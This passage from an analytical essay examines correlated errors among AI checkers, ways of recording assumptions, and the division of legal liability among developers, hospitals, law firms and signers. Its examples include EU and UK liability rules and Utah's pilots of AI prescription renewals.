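AI checkers also share errors when their input is sound. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two reviewers who each missed 20% of errors would have about 10% of all errors missed by both. Kohli estimates that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, using the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the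 time.

Other estimates are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, estimates that 21 are worth about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.34) than within a family (0.53), but Kohli found only a small difference. Using another company's model may therefore help somewhat, but a reviewer should not assume that it makes the check independent.

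Difficult questions can cause part of this overlap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one task, and notes that differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the models' agreement, because a question that every model gets wrong still looks settled. All these studies used tasks with short, fixed answers, so the correlation could differ for patent opinions or treatment advice.

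Adding more checkers can still help catch errors that are visible on the page. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also have accumulated and which somebody would have had to investigate.

### Recording who accepted what

Eigner and colleagues propose that a person make decisions at four points. Before any tool runs, the person states the claims, the criteria for success, and any interpretation that the system must not choose itself. After the tools run, the person reviews the interpretations the system chose. An audit then compares what the tools checked with what the author claimed, and the person decides what to do about each mismatch. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the results.

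If a claim would be true on one interpretation and false on another, the system checks both. The paper's example is the claim that the largest value of *x*e<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* of 0 or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only somebody who knows what the author meant can choose between the interpretations. The lawyer could likewise tell the company what would happen if the repair charge were rent and what would happen if it were not.

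The proposal is at an early stage. Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on only two claims, left out the audit, and had the same AI write every formal version. They acknowledge that the AI could have misread a claim the same way each time, and warn that "a claim misread the same way by every tool will look clean". They rely on a person who knows what the claim meant to catch such errors, which works only if that person also looks at claims that no tool has flagged.

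Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, sets out what acceptance should involve to avoid "unowned judgment", a conclusion shaped by AI that nobody is prepared to defend. Institutions would set checkpoints for important judgements, where somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. A log of AI use is not enough, because it might show that the tool had read "rent" as excluding repair charges, but not that the lawyer had considered the question. Ye illustrates the idea with peer review and journalism but has not tested it.

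The table shows how the lawyer's record for the hypothetical lease might look on 15 January 2027.

| Assumption | Kind | What would reverse the advice | Who accepted it, and on what basis | Until when | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is still six months | Fact | An amendment to nine months or more | The lawyer, who read the signed lease and asked the previous lawyer about amendments | The company gives notice | The lawyer, for her inquiries; the company, if it concealed an amendment |
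| The same landlord owns the building | Fact | A sale before the company gives notice | The lawyer, who searched the property register that morning | 15 January 2027 | The lawyer |
| The disputed $3,000 charge is not rent | Judgement | A court decides that it is rent, and the company has not paid it | The lawyer, from the wording of the lease; she still advised paying under protest | The company pays it, or 30 September 2027 | The lawyer, if her reading was careless; the company, if it rejected her advice to pay |
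| The company will have paid all its rent | Not yet knowable | Any rent unpaid on 30 September 2027 | The finance director, who agreed to check the balance on 23 September | 30 September 2027 | The company, if the lawyer warned it; otherwise the lawyer |

The last column is the lawyer's view of who should answer, and a court could disagree. The dates matter because an accepted fact can stop being true. If the company postponed its notice until March, the lawyer would have to search the register again.

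Yorke proposes a similar record for public bodies that rely on AI-produced evidence. It would name the person responsible for the assessment, identify the version of the model they tested, state what would trigger further action, and list the properties nobody had tested. A list of untested properties would also be useful in the lawyer's record, but Yorke has not tested whether such records improve decisions.

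People also need to be able to fill in the record honestly without being penalized for it. Ye points out that people hide their use of AI when they would lose professional credit for admitting it. A firm that treated every open assumption as a sign of poor work would probably get shorter lists of assumptions without getting better advice.

### How safety engineers treat assumptions

Safety engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system such as a drone is safe enough for a particular use. Many engineers draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which gives assumptions their own symbol and links each one to the claim that depends on it, so the reader can see which part of the argument would fail if an assumption were false. A list of assumptions at the end of a legal opinion seldom shows which conclusions depend on each one.

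Reviewers of assurance cases also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For instance, a test may have used an earlier version of the system. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards, and recommends it to counter confirmation bias. The lawyer could do the same by asking who would know if the parties had amended the lease. She would learn more that way than by searching the company's file for confirmation that they had not.

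*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt, with fields for the claim affected, the underlying assumptions, the severity, the reviewers' expertise, the event that would raise the doubt, how somebody will monitor it, and the risk that remains. The lawyer's table has no column for expertise, which would be useful for the repair charge because a patent lawyer's reading of a lease deserves less confidence than a property lawyer's.

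*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that assurance cases often contain implicit assumptions that can create false confidence, and that the review can become superficial without a systematic process. Assurance cases are also too elaborate for most professional advice. A drone manufacturer can spread the cost of preparing one over thousands of flights, but the lawyer has only one lease to review. She can still search for defeaters without drawing the diagram.

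### When a list becomes a disclaimer

A long list of assumptions may protect the adviser more than it informs the client, as American tax advisers' email disclaimers did. AI could make this worse, because it can produce lists faster than anyone can read them. If 11 lines of code contain about four unstated assumptions, a long report could contain hundreds. A client who received them all would probably ignore them, and the adviser could later point to the one that proved false.

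The adviser can avoid this by keeping the full record in her file and telling the client only about the open items that could reverse the advice. She should not list a fact that she could easily have checked. For each item, she should explain what would happen if the assumption were false and who needs to do what about it. ASOP 41 sets similarly demanding requirements for an actuary who wants to disclaim an assumption.

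If the adviser shortens the list, she may leave out something that turns out to matter. Keeping the full record reduces this risk, because a colleague can check it for items she wrongly dismissed. It also makes her accountable for the choice, because the record shows which items she knew about and did not mention.

A disclaimer for the lease might read, "This advice assumes that the tenant will comply with its obligations." The company would probably do nothing in response. The lawyer could instead write, "If you owe any rent on 30 September 2027, your lease will continue until 2032 and cost you about $1 million more. Get a written balance from the landlord by 23 September, and pay whatever it shows."

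## When should the developer, the firm or the hospital answer?

Developers, firms and hospitals should answer for the assumptions they could reasonably have checked, and courts can often hold them liable even when a lawyer or clinician signed the result. An injured patient may sue the hospital for its staff's mistakes or for its own carelessness in choosing software, and sometimes the developer for a defective product. A company that receives bad patent advice has fewer options, because product liability rarely covers purely financial losses and the vendor's contract may limit its liability.

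### Claims against someone other than the signer

In the invented case of the 425 mg dose, the hospital may have to pay for the nurse's carelessness because it employs her. A law firm usually has to pay when an associate's careless advice costs a client money. This kind of liability requires a careless employee, so it doesn't arise when a program makes an error that no member of staff could have noticed. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a hospital might not be liable for their mistakes unless patients reasonably believed that it employed them.

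The patient can instead argue that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals owe patients duties of their own, including maintaining safe equipment and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. A hospital might breach these duties if it introduced a dosing program without testing it on the hospital's own records, or if it did nothing despite knowing that staff on one ward kept swapping digits.

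Law firms have a comparable professional duty. The American Bar Association's model rules require partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. An unenforced ban on AI would probably not be enough. Breaching this professional duty leads to discipline and does not by itself entitle a client to damages, though a client may use the breach as evidence of negligence.

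A claim against the developer usually depends on whether its software counts as a product. US law holds makers liable for products with manufacturing faults, unsafe designs or inadequate warnings, but courts have not settled how far this applies to software. Etkin and Joralemon describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a claim about its design. The company's terms of service did not prevent the claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision.

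An older case shows why the choice of claim matters. *Machine learning in medicine* describes a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that software had recommended, although they were unsafe for her. A medical expert thought the doctor had failed to use his own judgement. The trial court dismissed the claims against both the doctor and the software company because it thought the expert did not know enough about programming. An appeal succeeded in 2018. The trial court had treated the case as a question about how the software worked, but a physician can tell that two drugs are unsafe for a patient without understanding the code.

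Contracts can also move a loss from one party to another. Suppose the vendor of the patent database in the bicycle light example promised current data but capped its liability at $20,000, the price of a year's subscription. If the missing patent costs the company $2 million, the company recovers 1% of its loss from the vendor and must seek the rest from its attorney.

A contractual cap on liability binds only the parties who agreed to it. If a hospital promises to cover a developer's losses, the promise determines which of them finally pays, but a patient can still sue either one. Some countries also limit what a contract can exclude. In England, a business cannot use its contract terms to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

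### The learned intermediary doctrine

A developer may argue that warning the patient was the clinician's job. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US product liability law, a drug or device maker that adequately warns the prescribing clinician does not normally have to warn the patient. Courts reason that the clinician knows the patient and can explain which risks matter to her. Malpractice and informed-consent law then require the clinician to pass the warnings on.

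Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine's effect depends on who receives the AI's advice. If a program in a hospital's records system suggests a dose to a prescriber, the prescriber stands between the developer and the patient, and the doctrine may protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn. If a chatbot gives the same advice directly to the patient, there is no intermediary and the developer loses that protection. Courts have not settled whether negligence, strict product liability or some other theory should then apply.

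Even when a clinician is involved, the doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient may still claim that the developer designed the program badly. *From “assistant” to “autonomous” (2026)* also argues that the two reasons for the doctrine fit generative AI poorly. The first is that physicians can turn a general warning into a judgement about a particular patient, but they may be less able than the developer to detect convincing evidence that a language model has invented. The second is that manufacturers once had no practical way to warn patients directly.

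For conditional outputs, much depends on what counts as an adequate warning. A prescriber can do almost nothing with a general label such as "verify all inputs". The doctrine should protect a developer much more readily if it displays "no kidney test on record; this dose assumes normal kidneys" beside the dose, because the prescriber then knows what to check for this patient before she prescribes.

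### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. It covers software, including AI. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The EU corrected the second date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

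Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the directive into national law when Reed Smith counted in about August 2026. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. A directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

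The directive should make it easier to find out what a program assumed. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to an injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes these presumptions as rebuttable, so the manufacturer can still try to disprove them.

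The patient who received 425 mg would still have to show that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The program multiplied correctly, so her best argument would be that developers should expect tired staff to swap digits, and that a safe program would have flagged a weight 27 kg above the one recorded at her last visit. A court might accept this if the program had access to an earlier weight, but probably not if it was her first visit.

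The directive will be of little use in patent and legal work because it covers individuals' injuries, property damage and loss of data, but not companies' lost profits. The company that lost $1 million because its lease continued could not use it to claim against the maker of the AI tool.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This last duty does not clearly cover an error in a single patient's chart, because a wrongly recorded weight of 85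 kg is still relevant to the dose.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Under the new liability rules, a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can help a patient prove a defect. For more than a year, however, patients will be able to use those rules but not to rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A lawyer's research tool would rarely count as high-risk in any case.

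### The final UK statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's position hardly changed from the draft, but that it added analysis of non-delegable duties and causation.

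Causation can be hard to prove when several people might have caught the same error. Suppose the patient argues that the developer should have asked the prescriber to confirm the weight. The developer may reply that a busy prescriber would have clicked "confirm" without looking, so the prompt would have made no difference. The experiments on human review make this reply plausible. A developer could therefore benefit from evidence that clinicians check badly, although that evidence should have encouraged it to design a better safeguard than a prompt.

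The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS explain that this meant technology whose outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, whose reasoning is opaque, and over which users have limited control. A language model that extracts facts from a chart fits this description, but a proof checker does not. Most conditional outputs therefore combine AI in the taskforce's sense with ordinary software. The combination should seldom change the result, because the taskforce applies existing law to AI, and existing law already governs the software.

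English product liability law is less settled on this point than the new EU directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but it defines products as goods or electricity, and it is unclear whether that includes software supplied without hardware. A patient in England would probably rely mainly on negligence, which requires showing that the developer or the hospital was careless.

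### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which a physician's name may appear on a prescription no physician has read. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The patient proves her identity and chooses a drug. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the AI checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

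The pilot depends on a contract with the state, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft". The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. Anyone harmed by Doctronic's AI can still sue the company, which must also cover claims against the state agencies that approved the pilot.

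#### Who reviews and who signs

In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly, and physicians review them afterwards. A co-founder of the company told Fortune (2026) that after that, physicians would review a random 10%. Every order carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

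Under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician solely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The office nonetheless tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The exemption is fair to a physician who has not seen the order, but her name then gives the patient less protection than it would on an ordinary prescription. The patient can still sue her, but would have to show that she was careless about an order she never read, perhaps in approving a bad protocol.

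#### What the renewals assume

The AI normally has access to a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not to the patient's full medical record. Suppose a hospital stops a woman's blood pressure drug because it is harming her kidneys. The old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data, and she may ask for more if she misunderstood the hospital's instructions. The AI could then renew the drug without breaking any of its rules.

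In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to the full record compulsory. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse why.

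The office pointed out that ordinary prescribers often lack full records too. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill based only on what they have dispensed. But the office acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her in person, and that an up-to-date record matters most in long-term illness. An emergency refill also covers only 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

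The office also argued that full records would add little because the approved list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent blood tests for several drugs on the list, including the diuretic chlorthalidone and two blood thinners. These proposals were sensible, but they weaken the argument that the list excluded the drugs for which missing information matters most.

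#### Insurance and the terms of service

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and IT Brief UK quoted its co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying, "We will take the risk." But according to the memorandum, the company's terms of service stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

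A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but a patient who read them could easily have concluded that suing was pointless. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Under its later guidance, companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry insurance covering the AI or set aside their own funds. Mandatory insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, though she must still win her claim.

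#### What has happened since

In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). The head of the board said its members had learned of the pilot from the news. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state continued the pilot but began meeting regularly with a working group from the board.

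TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers early results released by the state. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Without prior review, the AI would have sent that 9%, about 6.5% of all requests, to a pharmacy.

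The agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because the physicians based their decisions on information the AI had gathered. If a hospital had stopped a drug, but the pharmacy data didn't include this and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician would probably both have approved the renewal, and the state would have counted this as agreement. Comparing a sample of renewals with full medical records would be a better test. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is encouraging, but a patient harmed by a renewal might not know that the renewal was the cause.

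The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from the list and made prior review harder to end. Doctronic could originally apply to end it after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now needs its own 250. Origo reported in October 2026 that physicians still had to approve every renewal. The original agreement ran until that month, and the office has to decide on any extension.

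Utah has gone further with another company. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, they will review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them, and from then on they will review at least 10% each month. Every prescription will still carry a clinician's name.

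TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thought the Doctronic contract was murky about the company's accountability for injuries. The insurance requirement and the new limits on disclaimers address part of this criticism, but they do not settle how a court would judge an AI's decision. A court might ask what a careful physician would have done with the same pharmacy data, or whether a careful physician would have renewed the drug without more information.

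### Is it fair to blame the person who signs?

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it can be blamed, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the person. Porter and colleagues' "liability sink" is the legal version of the same problem.

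In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person remains nominally in charge. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before adopting it. A hospital that followed this approach would test whether prescribers catch false weights before making them answer for every dose.

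Blaming the signer also tends to leave the cause of the error in place. If a prescriber is held liable for one overdose, she may check weights more carefully, but the hospital's scales remain unconnected and the same program runs on every other ward. If every prescriber had to confirm every weight, at one extra minute per dose, a hospital that gives 100,000 weight-based doses a year would spend almost 1,700 hours on the checks.

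There are still good reasons to hold the signer responsible. A patient or client needs someone to ask, and should not have to work out which of four organisations supplied a bad number. A professional who might be sued or disciplined has a reason to read what she signs. Personal responsibility also protects her independence. If the hospital had to pay for every mistake, it would have a reason to make doctors follow the software whenever that reduced its expected costs, even when a doctor thought the software was wrong for a patient.

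These reasons depend on what the signer can do. The threat of a lawsuit cannot make a prescriber find a kidney problem that isn't in any record she can access, and a physician who never sees an order has no independence to protect. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* makes a similar point about English law, where a clinician's duties depend on what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. A signer should therefore always have to explain what she checked and why, but should have to pay only when she missed something that a competent person in her position would have found.

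### Dividing responsibility by who could have checked

One way to apply this is to make each party answer for the assumptions it could reasonably have checked. The table applies the idea to an automated renewal in Utah that harms a patient. It shows how responsibility might fairly be divided, though a court might decide differently.

| Assumption that proved false | Who could have checked it | Who should answer |
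|---|---|---|
| The person asking was the patient | Doctronic, through its identity check | Doctronic |
| No other doctor had stopped the drug | Doctronic, from the full record; a reviewing physician, by asking for it | Doctronic; also the physician, if something she saw should have made her ask |
| The patient had no side effects | The patient, if the AI asked clearly | The patient, if she knowingly gave a false answer; Doctronic, if the question was confusing |
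| The drug was safe to renew without a blood test | Doctronic and the state, when they agreed the list | Doctronic to the patient; the state to its legislature and voters |
| The patient had no illness that nobody had yet diagnosed | Perhaps nobody | Nobody was at fault |

The same approach fits the bicycle light search. The attorney could have checked the claim terms, the vendor could have checked its database, and the company could have checked its product description.

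The main difficulty is that a party could avoid responsibility by making sure it cannot check. If Doctronic never obtains full medical records, it can truthfully say that it did not know another doctor had stopped a drug. A fair rule would therefore depend on what a party could have arranged to know, not only on what it knew. Doctronic chose to offer renewals based on pharmacy data, so it should answer if the patient's record was available at a reasonable cost and would have shown the danger. Its position would be stronger if the patient had refused to share the record after a clear explanation of the risk, or if no usable record existed.

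Somebody also has to decide what counts as "a reasonable cost". Developers will think that hospitals can easily check weights, and hospitals will think that developers can easily add a warning. The parties can settle some of these arguments in advance by contract, for example by requiring the hospital to supply weights less than a week old and the developer to flag large changes. A contract that makes the hospital answer for all inputs would be easier to write, but it would give the developer no reason to add the warning.

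Several parties could often have checked the same assumption, and each may say that it relied on the others. *Beyond Automation* argues that responsibility can be shared "without becoming dissolved", and that courts must assess product defects, organisational failures and professional fault separately. Under English law, if several parties negligently caused the same injury, the patient can normally recover her full loss from any one of them, without waiting for the hospital and the developer to settle their shares. The party that pays can then claim a share from the others.

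### When nobody could have checked

Sometimes every party behaves reasonably and the assumption is still false. A patient may have an allergy that has never caused symptoms, or a competitor may have an unpublished patent application. If liability depends on who could have checked the assumption, nobody is liable for these losses, and the patient or client bears them.

This is acceptable for many clients. The bicycle light company can learn about secret applications from its attorney, set money aside and decide whether the profits justify the risk.

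It is harder to justify for patients, who seldom choose the system and cannot spread the loss over thousands of sales. The company that runs the system could instead have to pay regardless of fault. As an invented example, suppose one automated renewal in 50,000 causes an injury that nobody could have prevented, and the average loss is $200,000. Compensation would then cost $4 per renewal, before administrative costs. A company that claims its service is very safe should be able to afford such insurance.

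Lawmakers already accept versions of this idea. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for many treatment injuries regardless of fault. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. But New Zealand's scheme excludes ordinary consequences of treatment, and a patient in Finland must still show that the product was defective, which would be difficult if the software had worked as it should and only the facts were wrong.
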